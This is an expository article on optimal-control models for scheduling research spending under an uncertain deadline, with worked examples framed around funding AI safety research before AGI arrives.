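# Corner Solutions and Parallelization Penalties in Models of Research Scheduling

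## The scheduling problem: effort, knowledge and an uncertain deadline

Models of research scheduling are mathematical descriptions of how to spread limited research effort over time when the results are needed by an unknown date. Much of the recent work concerns AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems under control and acting as their developers intend. The deadline in this work is the arrival of AI that can do most of what human experts do. A philanthropic fund with a few billion dollars for safety research has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest for later. An AI company that divides its computing power between safety research and paying customers faces a similar decision every month.

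Some of these models recommend spending everything at a single date, and others recommend spending a few percent a year for decades. The recommendation depends heavily on what a model assumes happens to output per researcher when more people work at the same time. Concentrating the work in one year doesn't lower output per researcher if each additional researcher adds as much as the one before, but if researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work, output per researcher falls, a loss called the parallelization penalty.

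### The model

A planner starts with a budget B, which earns interest at a rate r while unspent. At each date t the planner chooses the effort x(t), meaning the money or researcher time that goes into the work per year. Effort builds the research stock R(t), all the relevant knowledge accumulated by date t. The function g gives the within-period returns: how much the stock grows in a year in which effort is x. Writing M(t) for the money still in hand, and a prime for a rate of change per year:

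M′(t) = r·M(t) − x(t), starting from M(0) = B

R′(t) = g(x(t))

Then the deadline arrives, and knowledge produced afterwards comes too late. The success function Q(R) is the probability that things go well if the deadline arrives when the stock is R. Since the date is uncertain, the planner averages over the possible dates, weighting each by its probability density p(t), and looks for the schedule that makes this average as large as possible:

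∫ p(t)·Q(R(t)) dt

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, get this system by switching off the optional features of a larger model with around 40 free parameters. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas.) Their g is a power of effort, g(x) = x^η, where η is the returns exponent. Doubling a year's spending doubles that year's progress if η = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.23 if η = 0.3, their guess for research. Their Q is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat while knowledge is scarce, then steep, then flat again.

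The model assumes that one planner controls all the effort, that nothing the planner does moves the deadline, and that nobody else contributes research. Cook and Corlouer make the same assumptions and expect the neglect of outside research to be their model's biggest weakness, especially for people who think the deadline is far off. Timing can also matter for reasons these equations omit. Toby Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project lists several, including nearsightedness (it is hard to tell long in advance which work will prove useful) and serial depth (some work has to follow other work).

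The idea of interest also applies better to money than to labour. In a discussion under the essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, its author points out that people can store labour for later only by turning it into capital and back. A field can still do something like saving if some of its researchers recruit and train others, in which case r stands for the resulting growth.

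### Survival probability and hazard

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too limited to determine when AI will transform the world, and that planning should account for this uncertainty. Two quantities represent the uncertainty in the calculations. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that the deadline has not arrived by date t. The hazard h(t) is the probability per year that the deadline arrives at t, given that it has not arrived before then.

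The hazard summed over a period is larger than the probability that the event happens in that period, because the later hazard applies only if the event has not happened already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example, though its hazard is for an AI catastrophe rather than a research deadline. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

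More realistic numbers come from a survey of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent. These figures combine median answers to two questions, so they need not match any single expert's view, but they can be used to fill in a table.

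| Period | Survival probability at the end | Chance of arrival in the period, seen from 2026 | The same chance for someone still waiting when the period begins | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2039–2050 | 0.60 | 20% | 25% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 0.40 | 20% | 33% | 2.7% |
| 2065–2100 | 0.20 | 20% | 50% | 2.0% |

As of 2026, the deadline is equally likely to fall in each of the four periods. If it hasn't arrived by 2065, however, the chance that it arrives before the end of the century is 50%. By then, 60 of the original 100 percentage points have been ruled out, and 20 of the remaining 40 fall within the century.

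Other forecasters estimate a far higher hazard. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a 10 November post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That leaves a survival probability of between 0.35 and 0.65 after about fourteen months, compared with 0.98 under the hazard in the table's top row. The two milestones differ somewhat, but a planner's problem would be very different depending on which forecast they believed.

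Survival probability matters for scheduling because knowledge gained at date t helps only if the deadline comes after t. Suppose for now that Q rises in proportion to R, so that every unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the chance of success. The planner then weights each year's progress by the survival probability at that date and maximizes the total of S(t)·g(x(t)).

### Two years and 100 units of effort

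The smallest useful case has two years, 100 units of effort and no interest. There is a 20 percent chance that the deadline falls between the two years; otherwise it falls after year two. Call the effort in the two years x₁ and x₂. With probability 0.2 only year one's work is ready in time, and with probability 0.8 all of it is, so the expected research stock at the deadline is

0.2·g(x₁) + 0.8·[g(x₁) + g(x₂)] = g(x₁) + 0.8·g(x₂)

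If returns are linear, with g(x) = x, a unit of effort is worth 1 in year one and 0.8 in year two, however many units are already assigned to that year. Every unit is worth more in year one, so all 100 go there.

Now take square-root returns, g(x) = √x, which is the case η = ½. A little extra effort adds 1/(2√x₁) in year one and 0.8/(2√x₂) in year two. As long as these differ, the planner can gain by moving some effort to the year where it adds more. The moving stops when they are equal:

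1/(2√x₁) = 0.8/(2√x₂), so √x₂ = 0.8·√x₁, and x₂ = 0.64·x₁

Since x₁ and x₂ must sum to 100, x₁ = 100/1.64, or about 61, and x₂ is about 39. The last unit of effort is then worth the same in both years, because 1/(2 × 7.81) and 0.8/(2 × 6.25) both come to 0.064.

The next table gives the expected stock under four schedules. Knowledge is on a different scale for each kind of returns, so values are comparable only within a column.

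| Effort in year one / year two | Linear returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | **100** | 10.0 |
| 61 / 39 | 92.2 | **12.8** |
| 50 / 50 | 90 | 12.7 |
| 0 / 100 | 80 | 8.0 |

A planner who assumes linear returns and puts all effort into year one loses about 22 percent of the attainable stock if returns actually follow a square root. A planner who makes the opposite mistake, splitting effort 61/39 when returns are linear, loses about 8 percent. With square-root returns, an even split does almost as well as the best one, so the exact ratio matters much less than putting some effort into both years.

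Economists call the linear answer a corner solution because the best choice lies at the edge of what is allowed. At 100/0, a unit of effort is still worth more in year one than in year two, but year two has no effort left to move forward. The 61/39 split is an interior solution, which means it lies strictly between the limits. The planner stops there because a small shift in either direction gains nothing.

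A corner solution can be at an upper limit as well as at zero. If the planner could employ at most 70 units a year, the best schedule under the linear model would be 70 units in the first year and the remaining 30 in the second. The work is split between the years only because of the cap. Over many years, the same logic tends to give a "bang-bang" schedule, which is always at either its minimum or its maximum rate.

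Corner and interior solutions also respond differently to new information. If the chance of an early deadline drops from 20 percent to 1 percent, the linear schedule stays at 100/0, although the choice hardly matters because an even split would give 99.5 instead of 100. The square-root schedule moves to roughly 50.5/49.5. If the chance instead rises to between 35 and 65 percent, the range that Lifland and colleagues give for the period before 2028, the square-root schedule would put between 70 and 89 units in year one, while the linear schedule would still be 100/0.

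### Three places for diminishing returns

Diminishing returns mean that each extra unit of something adds less than the one before. In the example, they applied to a single year's effort, through g. They can also apply to accumulated knowledge, through Q, or to whatever the effort is taken from. People use the same phrase for all three, but they lead to different schedules.

The parallelization penalty should be modeled as diminishing returns to each year's effort. It depends on how much work happens at once and starts afresh each year, so spreading the work over several years avoids some of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes a penalty of this kind in a model of an AI company. Half of the company's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research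 receives. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Returns diminish as knowledge accumulates, and they do not reset. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, its difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. The value of an extra unit of work is therefore roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work anyone will do before the solution is needed.

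It is tempting to conclude that this, too, must spread the work out. Put the square root from the two-year example on the total stock instead of on each year's effort, and the planner's objective becomes

0.2·√x₁ + 0.8·√(x₁ + x₂)

The two efforts always sum to 100, so the second term is fixed at 8. Only the first term can change, and it is largest when x₁ = 100. The same curve that gave a 61/39 split inside g gives a 100/0 split inside Q. Cotton-Barratt uses diminishing returns as an argument for early work. If the deadline comes soon, little work will have been done by then, so each unit of work adds more, and only people working now can do it.

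The remaining reason to spread effort over time lies in the use it is taken from. Gan models the value customers get from computing power as a square root, so each further cut of the same size takes away more value than the last. In that model, cutting the customers' share from 45 percent of the total to about 35 reduces the value of their service by 11.5 percent. By the same formula, a further cut of the same size would remove about another 13 percent of the original value. A planner who bears that loss has a reason to avoid very deep cuts at any one time, even if safety researchers never get in each other's way.

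The drafting history of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* shows how much a spending schedule can depend on whether leftover money counts in the objective. An early draft's objective was only to prevent extinction, and under some conditions its model spent 100 percent of the budget at a certain point. The final version's objective also includes the logarithm of the money left over after AGI arrives. With AGI expected around 2050, its recommended spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. The model assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, with no parallelization penalty, so this slow schedule isn't a result of crowding among researchers, though it could be mistaken for one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers the same competition between safety and other uses of money across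 a whole economy, and finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worth spending in most of its scenarios.

Mistakes also arise when someone applies a measurement from one setting to another. If each new researcher in a field achieves less than earlier ones did, too many people may be working at once, in which case a slower schedule would help. Or the easy results may be gone, in which case slowing down would not make the next result easier to find. Cook and Corlouer separate these effects in their full model by giving the existing research stock its own exponent, which determines whether new research gets easier or harder as knowledge accumulates. Their labels can still be confusing, because they call research "highly serial" when this exponent is negative, meaning that progress gets harder as the stock grows. A different parameter, η, represents the loss from many people working in the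 same year.

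## Why linear returns put all the effort at one date

In the two-year example, a planner with linear returns put all 100 units of effort into year one. Over any number of years, such a planner still puts all the effort at one date. This holds even when unspent money earns interest, although the best date may then be well in the future. To see why, assume that g(x) = x and that Q rises in proportion to R.

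### The value of a dollar saved until date t

With Q proportional to R, the planner weights each year's progress by the survival probability, as before. Linear returns make a year's progress equal to its effort, so swapping the order of integration in the expected research stock gives

∫ p(t)·R(t) dt = ∫ S(t)·x(t) dt

Interest enters through the budget. A dollar that the planner sets aside today for date t will have grown to e^(rt) dollars by then. Write b(t) for the part of today's budget set aside for date t, so that x(t) = e^(rt)·b(t). The objective is now

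∫ S(t)·e^(rt)·b(t) dt, where the b(t) add up to B

The factor V(t) = S(t)·e^(rt) is the value of a dollar saved until t, which is the amount it will have grown to times the probability that spending it then is still in time. Since the b(t) add up to B, no schedule can be worth more than B times the maximum of V. The planner reaches this limit by saving the whole budget for the date when V peaks, and moving any of the money to another date lowers the total.

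Interest makes V grow at the rate r, and the hazard makes it shrink at the rate h(t), so its net growth rate is r − h(t). Saving is therefore worthwhile while the hazard is below r. If the hazard starts below r and keeps rising, the planner should save everything until the hazard reaches r and spend everything at that moment. But where a falling hazard drops below r, V is at a local minimum, so spending at any nearby date would be better.

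### An example with a rising hazard

Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a year, so h(t) = 0.02t, and money earns 8 percent. The survival probability is then S(t) = e^(−0.01t²), which puts the median deadline a little over eight years away, and

V(t) = e^(0.08t − 0.01t²)

The hazard reaches 8 percent at year 4, so the planner spends everything then. There is a 15 percent chance that the deadline arrives before year 4 and the whole fund achieves nothing. In the other 85 percent of cases, the fund has grown by 38 percent. On average, each dollar of the original budget is therefore worth 0.85 × 1.38, or e^0.16, which is about 1.17. This is a gain of about 17 percent over spending at once.

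| Year in which the planner spends everything | Survival probability | Size of the fund at 8% (start = 1) | V(t) at 8% interest | V(t) at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.38 | **1.17** | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 1.16 | **1.28** |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 2.23 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

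At 10 percent interest, the best date moves to year 5, the whole budget moves with it, and the gain rises to 28 percent. But the planner loses little by getting the date slightly wrong. Spending at year 4 instead gives up only about 1 percent of the attainable value.

### The switching function

The shortcut with b(t) works because the problem is so simple. The general tool is Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that any optimal schedule has to satisfy, named after the Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin. It replaces the choice of a whole schedule with a separate choice at each date, and it does this by putting a price on the money that the planner holds back. This shadow price, λ(t), is the amount by which the objective would rise if the planner had one more dollar at date t. The Hamiltonian, H, adds the value of current effort to the value of the change in the money stock:

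H = S(t)·x + λ(t)·(r·M − x) = λ(t)·r·M + [S(t) − λ(t)]·x

At each date, the best effort is the one that makes H as large as possible. But H is a straight line in x, and the highest point of a sloping line over an interval is always at one end. Roughan (2016), in *Variational Methods & Optimal Control*, puts it in terms of derivatives: the derivative of H with respect to effort doesn't depend on effort, so unless it happens to be zero, no intermediate value can be the maximum. The derivative is the switching function,

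σ(t) = S(t) − λ(t)

When σ is positive the planner works at the maximum rate, and when it is negative at the minimum. (If σ stays at zero for a while, its sign doesn't settle the matter, and intermediate effort can be optimal on what control theorists call a singular arc.)

The maximum principle also gives the price, λ(t) = λ₀·e^(−rt), which falls at the rate r because a dollar held earlier has longer to earn interest. With this price, the switching function σ is positive exactly when S(t)·e^(rt) > λ₀. This adds a threshold to the earlier rule, so that spending takes place when V(t) exceeds λ₀, the value of one extra dollar in the starting budget.

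Roughan's example is a fishery, and the equations are nearly the same. Fish multiply at a fixed rate, as money does in a fund, and the harvester discounts later catches, much as a constant hazard discounts later research. The solution there is to fish at the maximum rate throughout, because Roughan gives no value to fish left at the end and doesn't require the stock to stay above zero, so the shadow price of a fish is zero. A planner who can't overdraw the fund has to put a positive price on money, and that price can make waiting worthwhile.

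### Caps on yearly effort

A planner with no cap on effort has no best rate of effort. If σ were positive for any length of time, more effort would always be better, and Roughan warns that a linear problem generally has no solution unless the control has bounds. As the cap rises, the solution approaches a single burst. Woodward (2024), in *Optimal control with constraints and MRAP problems*, shows the same limit for a person eating a cake who prefers to eat sooner and whose utility is proportional to the amount eaten. To finish the cake in ten seconds, the person must eat a tenth of it per second, and as the time shrinks to zero, the rate goes to infinity. Woodward interprets this in practice as eating the cake as fast as possible.

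If annual spending is capped, the planner spends at the cap over a continuous period instead of all at once. In the rising-hazard example, with 8 percent interest, a starting budget of 100 and a cap of 34.3 per year, the planner spends nothing for two years, then spends at the cap from year 2 to year 6, when the money runs out. V is 1.13 at both ends of this period and higher in between, so the threshold λ₀ is 1.13. The expected research stock is about 116, compared with 117 without the cap. Spending at the cap from the start would exhaust the budget after 3.3 years and give an expected stock of 110.

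Raising the annual limit tenfold shortens the spending period to about five months around year 4. Lowering the limit to about 17 a year makes the period run from today until year 8. So a planner who would ideally wait four years may still have to start immediately, because the work won't fit into a shorter period. If the limit is below 8 a year, interest alone covers the spending and the fund never runs out.

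Limits like this are common. In *An Optimal Control Model of Product Improvement R&D*, Shishko (1971) considers the Air Force trying to improve a jet engine while its chief R&D officer, or Congress, limits the rate of spending. A research field may instead be limited by the number of qualified people, whatever its budget. The optimal schedule under a cap can look as gradual as one that avoids a parallelization penalty, but each researcher produces as much at the cap as below it.

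By 1956 mathematicians were calling controls that jump between their limits "bang-bang". Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1956) studied them in connection with control circuits in *On the “bang-bang” control problem*. Roughan's example is a car that has to travel between two spots as quickly as possible and be at rest when it arrives. The driver accelerates as hard as possible for half the time and brakes as hard as possible for the other half. The number of jumps depends on how often the switching function changes sign, which is once for the car and twice in the capped research example.

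Woodward adapts another case from a standard text, Kamien and Schwartz's *Dynamic Optimization* (1991), and it fits people better than money. An asset yields output at a rate r, and its owner can consume or reinvest the output but can't consume the asset itself. The share reinvested must be between zero and one, so the problem needs no added limits. The best plan is to reinvest everything until 1/r years before a known end date and consume everything after that.

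The same arithmetic applies to a field that can grow 20 percent a year if all its researchers spend their time training others. With a deadline exactly ten years off, everyone should train others for five years and then do research for five. This plan is also extreme, because nobody does research in the first half. It yields about 13.6 years of research for every initial researcher, compared with 10 if nobody trains anyone.

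### When there is no best date

A constant hazard gives the linear model its strangest results. The survival probability is then e^(−ht), so

V(t) = e^((r − h)t)

If r is below h, V falls from the start and the planner should spend everything now. If r is above h, V rises forever. Whatever date the planner picks, waiting another year would be better by a factor of e^(r − h), so there is no best date. The planner can't wait forever either, because money that is never spent buys no research. With a hazard of 8 percent, the planner should spend everything today if the interest rate is 7.9 percent, but would always gain by waiting longer if it is 8.1 percent. At exactly 8 percent, which economists call a knife-edge case, every schedule that eventually uses up the budget is equally good.

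A classic economics paper, Spence and Starrett's *Most Rapid Approach Paths in Accumulation Problems* (1975), helps explain the flip. As Woodward reports it, the result covers problems in which the yearly payoff can take the form A(K) + N(K)·K′, where K is some stock and K′ its rate of change. The best policy is then to bring the stock to a particular level as fast as possible. Spending equals r·M − M′, so the research problem with constant hazard has this form, with money as the stock. Integrating by parts, the value of any schedule that uses up the money at some date is

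B + (r − h)·∫ e^(−ht)·M(t) dt

If r exceeds h, every dollar still in the fund adds to the total, so a bigger fund is always better and there is no target level. If h exceeds r, every dollar still in the fund subtracts from the total, so the target level is zero and the planner should empty the fund at once.

People reason this way about real money. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, Trammell points out that at stock-market returns of about 7 percent, money doubles roughly every decade. Over a century it grows by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand, and any reason to spend now rather than in a hundred years has to outweigh that growth. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year would not, because the probability of surviving the century would still be 37 percent, leaving a factor of about 380 in favour of waiting. The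 hazard would have to be almost 7 percent a year to offset the growth.

The post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* makes a similar comparison for gifts to the very poor. Real returns on shares have averaged about 5.2 percent a year, while the income threshold of the world's poorest tenth has risen by 2.62 percent a year. As long as that continues, money for the poor becomes more useful the longer a donor invests it. In the comments, the author redoes the calculation, assuming that extra income loses its value faster than under the original logarithm, and finds a finite best date to give.

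Setting an end date T also gives the model an optimum, but a rather trivial one, since the planner just waits until T. Woodward asks students what happens in the reinvestment example as the end date goes to infinity. The date of the switch to consumption also goes to infinity, so the owner never consumes anything.

### Are corner solutions a mistake?

Putting the whole budget at year 4 is the correct solution when returns are linear. If each dollar buys 1.17 units of expected knowledge at year 4 and less at any other time, moving any dollar to another year lowers the expected total. Spreading the money would reduce the risk of losing all of it, but a planner for whom Q is linear cares only about the average. A small donor is often close to this position. Someone giving $10,000 to a field that spends hundreds of millions won't crowd it or noticeably change the value of the next piece of knowledge,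 so they have no reason to split the money between years just to diversify.

The more serious objection is that a tiny change in beliefs shouldn't move an entire budget. In the rising-hazard example, the date of the burst at least moves gradually, by six months for each extra percentage point of interest. The problem is worse when the hazard rises and then falls. The expert survey used earlier implies a hazard of this kind, highest between 2050 and 2065. If we treat the hazard as constant within each period and end the calculation in 2100, a dollar saved until each date has the following value.

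| Interest rate | Spend in 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | **1.00** | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 2.2% | 1.00 | **1.06** | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 2.3% | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.98 | **1.10** |
| 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.99 | 2.81 | **8.09** |

When the assumed return rises from 2.2 to 2.3 percent, the best date jumps from 2039 to 2100. Nobody knows future returns to a tenth of a percentage point, so a fund that followed this advice literally could move its entire budget by 61 years after a small change in its forecast.

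The value of the plan doesn't jump when the best date does. A planner who spends in 2039 when the rate turns out to be 2.3 percent loses less than 2 percent compared with waiting until 2100. The schedule is unstable only where two dates are almost equally good, so the choice between them matters little. The objection is a good reason not to treat the exact date as advice, but it doesn't show that the model has the values wrong. Some corners are also very stable. The range that Lifland and colleagues give for the period before 2028 implies an average hazard of roughly 37 to 90 percent a year. Ordinary investment returns are far lower, so anyone who believes that forecast and assumes linear returns should spend at once, even if they then revise their estimates by a large amount.

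One might hope that admitting uncertainty about the hazard would smooth the schedule. Unfortunately it doesn't. Suppose the hazard is constant but the planner thinks it equally likely to be 4 percent or 12 percent, and money earns 6 percent. Averaging the two survival probabilities gives

V(t) = ½·e^(0.02t) + ½·e^(−0.06t)

This falls from 1 to about 0.88 by year 14, returns to 1 after about 30 years and then grows without limit, so the planner again has no best date. It grows because the longer the deadline fails to arrive, the more likely it is that the hazard is the low one, in which case saving is the better choice. In a linear model, uncertainty about the hazard changes the value of spending at each date, but it never creates a reason to divide the money between dates.

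Woodward advises modellers to be careful with linear functions, because they often produce corner solutions that make little intuitive sense and may lack the economic meaning the modeller intended. Economists who study research spending have often assumed curvature from the outset. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) consider a firm that wins a prize once it has made a certain amount of progress, with decreasing returns to effort at each moment. The firm's best plan is to work steadily harder as it nears the end. If returns are linear instead and there are no start-up costs, a firm that values the prize above the total cost does the whole project instantly on the first day, since delay only postpones the profit.

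The bottom row of the survey table poses a further problem for a planner who controls most of a field's money. At 5 percent interest, waiting until 2100 looks eight times as good as spending now, even though there is an 80 percent chance that the deadline comes first. All of the advantage comes from the other 20 percent of cases, in which the fund has grown about fortyfold. If spending the budget today would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, a straight-line Q implies that spending the larger fund would raise it by about 200 points, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

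## Diminishing value of accumulated knowledge, and why it does not always spread the work

A success function Q that levels off as it approaches 100 percent avoids the impossible 200-point gain. Q is then concave, so knowledge has diminishing returns. Returns to each year's effort are still linear here, with g(x) = x, so adding researchers in a given year doesn't make each one less productive.

In the two-year example, all the effort stayed in year one even with a square root applied to the total stock. This holds much more generally.

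### Without interest, everything still goes at once

Suppose money earns no interest, knowledge never goes out of date, and a dollar buys the same amount of research in every year. The research stock can then never exceed B. A planner who spends the whole budget on the first day has a stock of B from that day on, so no other schedule can yield more knowledge by the deadline, whenever it arrives. Spending everything on the first day is therefore optimal for any forecast of the deadline and any degree of concavity in Q, as long as Q rises with R.

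It does need all three assumptions. If year one's knowledge in the two-year example is worthless by the end of year two, the planner maximizes

0.2·√x₁ + 0.8·√x₂

and the best split becomes roughly 6/94. Each year now has its own stock, so the curve in Q acts as if it were a curve in g. Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about efforts that reduce the risk of human extinction only temporarily: donors should spend a proportion of the budget in each period, rather than all or none of it.

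Rising productivity has the same effect as interest. If a dollar buys 8 percent more research each year, a dollar held until date t buys e^(0.08t) times as much. Gan's work on risk ceilings includes both rising productivity and the aging of knowledge in its analysis of when AI developers should pause to do safety research. Knowledge from an early pause protects more of the development that follows, but more of that knowledge is out of date by the time the strongest models arrive. Stronger models can also make later safety research more productive.

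### Interest and the singular arc

With interest, the planner has a reason to hold some money back. The Hamiltonian now needs a second price, ν(t), for the value of one more unit of knowledge at date t:

H = p(t)·Q(R) + ν(t)·x + λ(t)·(r·M − x)

Although Q is curved, x still appears only to the first power. The coefficient on x is again a switching function:

σ(t) = ν(t) − λ(t), where ν(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ p(s)·Q′(R(s)) ds and λ(t) = μ·e^(−rt)

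Here μ is the shadow value of money at the start, written λ₀ in the linear model. A unit of knowledge gained at t helps at every later date when the deadline might arrive, so ν sums over those dates.

In the linear model σ usually crossed zero and moved on. With a concave Q it can stay there, because spending lowers the value of further knowledge and so pulls σ back down whenever it starts to rise. That produces a singular arc. *Numerical solving of an optimal control problem in large time horizon* (2025), a paper on guiding aerial vehicles, describes the usual way to find the rate of effort on such an arc, which is to differentiate the switching function until the control appears. Differentiating σ(t) = 0 once gives

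p(t)·Q′(R(t)) = r·μ·e^(−rt)

The left side is the benefit per year of having already spent a dollar, in case the deadline arrives now. The right side is the value of the interest the dollar would have earned. On a singular arc the two are equal, so the planner gains nothing by spending slightly earlier or later.

Differentiating again gives the rate of effort:

x(t) = [r + p′(t)/p(t)] / [−Q″(R)/Q′(R)]

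The denominator measures how quickly the value of extra knowledge falls as the stock grows. When that value falls quickly, x is small because a little spending keeps the two sides equal.

The condition also limits when gradual spending can be optimal. If Q is concave, a unit of knowledge gained at t is worth at most S(t)·Q′(R(t)), since its value can only fall as the stock grows. Together with the singular-arc condition, this implies that the hazard on the arc can't exceed r. With ordinary investment returns of around 5 percent, gradual spending can therefore be optimal at the hazards of 1.7 to 2.7 percent implied by the expert survey, but not at the hazards of 37 percent or more implied by Lifland and colleagues' forecast, however sharply Q levels off.

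### $62.5 million now and $3 million a year

A convenient concave function is

Q(R) = 1 − e^(−aR)

in which each unit of research removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a curve of the same general kind in a model of the race to build AGI. Its probability of safe AGI starts at zero and rises towards certainty with diminishing returns, although the input is years of research before deployment, which nobody can buy all at once.

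For this Q, the denominator in the formula for x is simply a. With a constant hazard, p(t) = h·e^(−ht), so p′/p = −h and effort on the arc is

x = (r − h)/a

Suppose the fund has $100 million and earns 8 percent, the hazard is 5 percent, and a is 0.01 per $1 million. At that value of a, about $69 million of research halves the chance of failure. Steady spending is (0.08 − 0.05)/0.01 = 3, or $3 million a year. Paying for this indefinitely from interest at 8 percent takes a reserve of $37.5 million. The planner spends the other $62.5 million on the first day.

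| Schedule | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| $100 million at once | 63.2% |
| **$62.5 million at once, then $3 million a year** | **66.5%** |
| $50 million at once, then $4 million a year | 66.3% |
| Nothing at once, then $8 million a year | 61.5% |
| Nothing for ten years, then the whole fund | 54.1% |

The best plan never touches the reserve, even though the reserve is worthless to this planner once the deadline arrives. This is because the average wait for the deadline is 20 years, and in that time the reserve pays for $60 million of research. The plan takes 12.5 years to overtake a planner who spent everything at once. There is a 46 percent chance that the deadline comes sooner, in which case spending everything would have been better.

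The linear model had no best date at these rates. Concavity produces one by making each additional dollar less useful. It also removes the sudden switch at r = h, as the next table shows for the same $100 million fund.

| Hazard | a, per $1 million | Spent at once | Spent each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | $12.5 million | $7 million |
| 5% | 0.005 | $25 million | $6 million |
| 5% | 0.01 | $62.5 million | $3 million |
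| 5% | 0.02 | $81.25 million | $1.5 million |
| 7% | 0.01 | $87.5 million | $1 million |
| 8% or more | any | $100 million | nothing |

In the three rows with a 5 percent hazard, doubling *a* makes *Q* level off sooner and leads the planner to spend more immediately, contrary to the usual intuition about diminishing returns. Early research achieves most of the available benefit, so saving money for later research is less useful. If the hazard is at least *r*, the formula gives zero or negative spending on the arc, and the planner spends everything immediately.

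The size of the fund affects only the start of the schedule. With $200 million, the planner would spend $162.5 million at once and then the same $3 million a year. With $20 million, the planner would save for about eight years until the fund reached $37.5 million, then begin spending the interest.

If the original fund can spend at most $20 million a year, it spends that much for about 4.4 years and then $3 million a year. Tsur and Zemel (2000), in *R&D policies for desalination technologies*, find the same kind of schedule for desalination research. In their model, research spending enters linearly and has a maximum rate, while accumulated knowledge lowers the cost of each cubic metre of desalinated water and slowly becomes obsolete. If the research is worth doing at all, the best programme starts immediately at the maximum rate and continues until knowledge reaches a target path, where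 the savings from a little more knowledge just cover interest and obsolescence. If the region starts with plenty of cheap fresh water, the programme then slows down, because better desalination isn't needed so soon.

In *Optimal transition to backstop substitutes for nonrenewable resources*, Tsur and Zemel (2003) find that research should start at the highest affordable rate and slow down later. They contrast this with earlier economic models, which typically recommended research programmes that build to a single peak and then decline, sometimes after an initial delay. Their result depends on knowledge lowering costs continuously, so that even partial progress is useful.

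### An S-shaped success function

Partial progress may be nearly useless in safety research, because half of a method for controlling an AI system might not control it at all. The flat start of an S-shaped Q represents this. Q is convex in its lower part, so each unit of knowledge there adds more than the one before.

This changes the best schedule in two ways. First, a singular arc can't be optimal on the convex part. *Singular arcs in the generalized Goddard's Problem*, a paper on a classic rocket-ascent problem, notes that a zero switching function doesn't by itself make an arc optimal, and that further tests are necessary. In the research problem, an arc passes the relevant test only if Q is concave at the current stock. A planner at the bottom of the S should therefore cross the flat part in a single burst, or as fast as a cap allows, rather than spend a little each year. Second, waiting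 can be worthwhile even when the hazard is higher than the interest rate.

Suppose the chance of success is

Q(R) = R²/(R² + 100²)

with R in millions of dollars. This gives 4 percent at $20 million, 14 percent at $40 million and 50 percent at $100 million. The fund has $40 million and earns 8 percent, and the hazard is 10 percent. Under any concave Q, the planner would spend everything today. Here that gives a 13.8 percent chance of success. If the planner instead waits a little over eight years, until the fund has grown to $77 million, there is only a 44 percent chance of still being in time, but the research then succeeds with probability 37.5 percent. The overall chance is 16.4 percent. Spending half the fund today and the other half at the later date gives 13.4 percent, which is worse than either.

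Waiting is better for a small fund because doubling the fund almost quadruples its chance of success. If the fund grows 8 percent a year, that chance therefore grows nearly 16 percent a year, which is more than the hazard takes away. The advantage shrinks as the fund gets bigger, and at $77 million the chance of success grows only as fast as the hazard reduces it. A fund that starts above this size should spend everything at once.

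Without interest or rising productivity, the planner spends everything on the first day under an S-shaped Q too.

### Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns

If we put Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns into the example with 8 percent interest and a 5 percent hazard, the planner again spends $62.5 million of the $100 million at once. Spending then starts at about $1.9 million a year and grows by 3 percent annually. If the hazard were 8 percent or more, the planner would spend everything immediately, as with the exponential curve.

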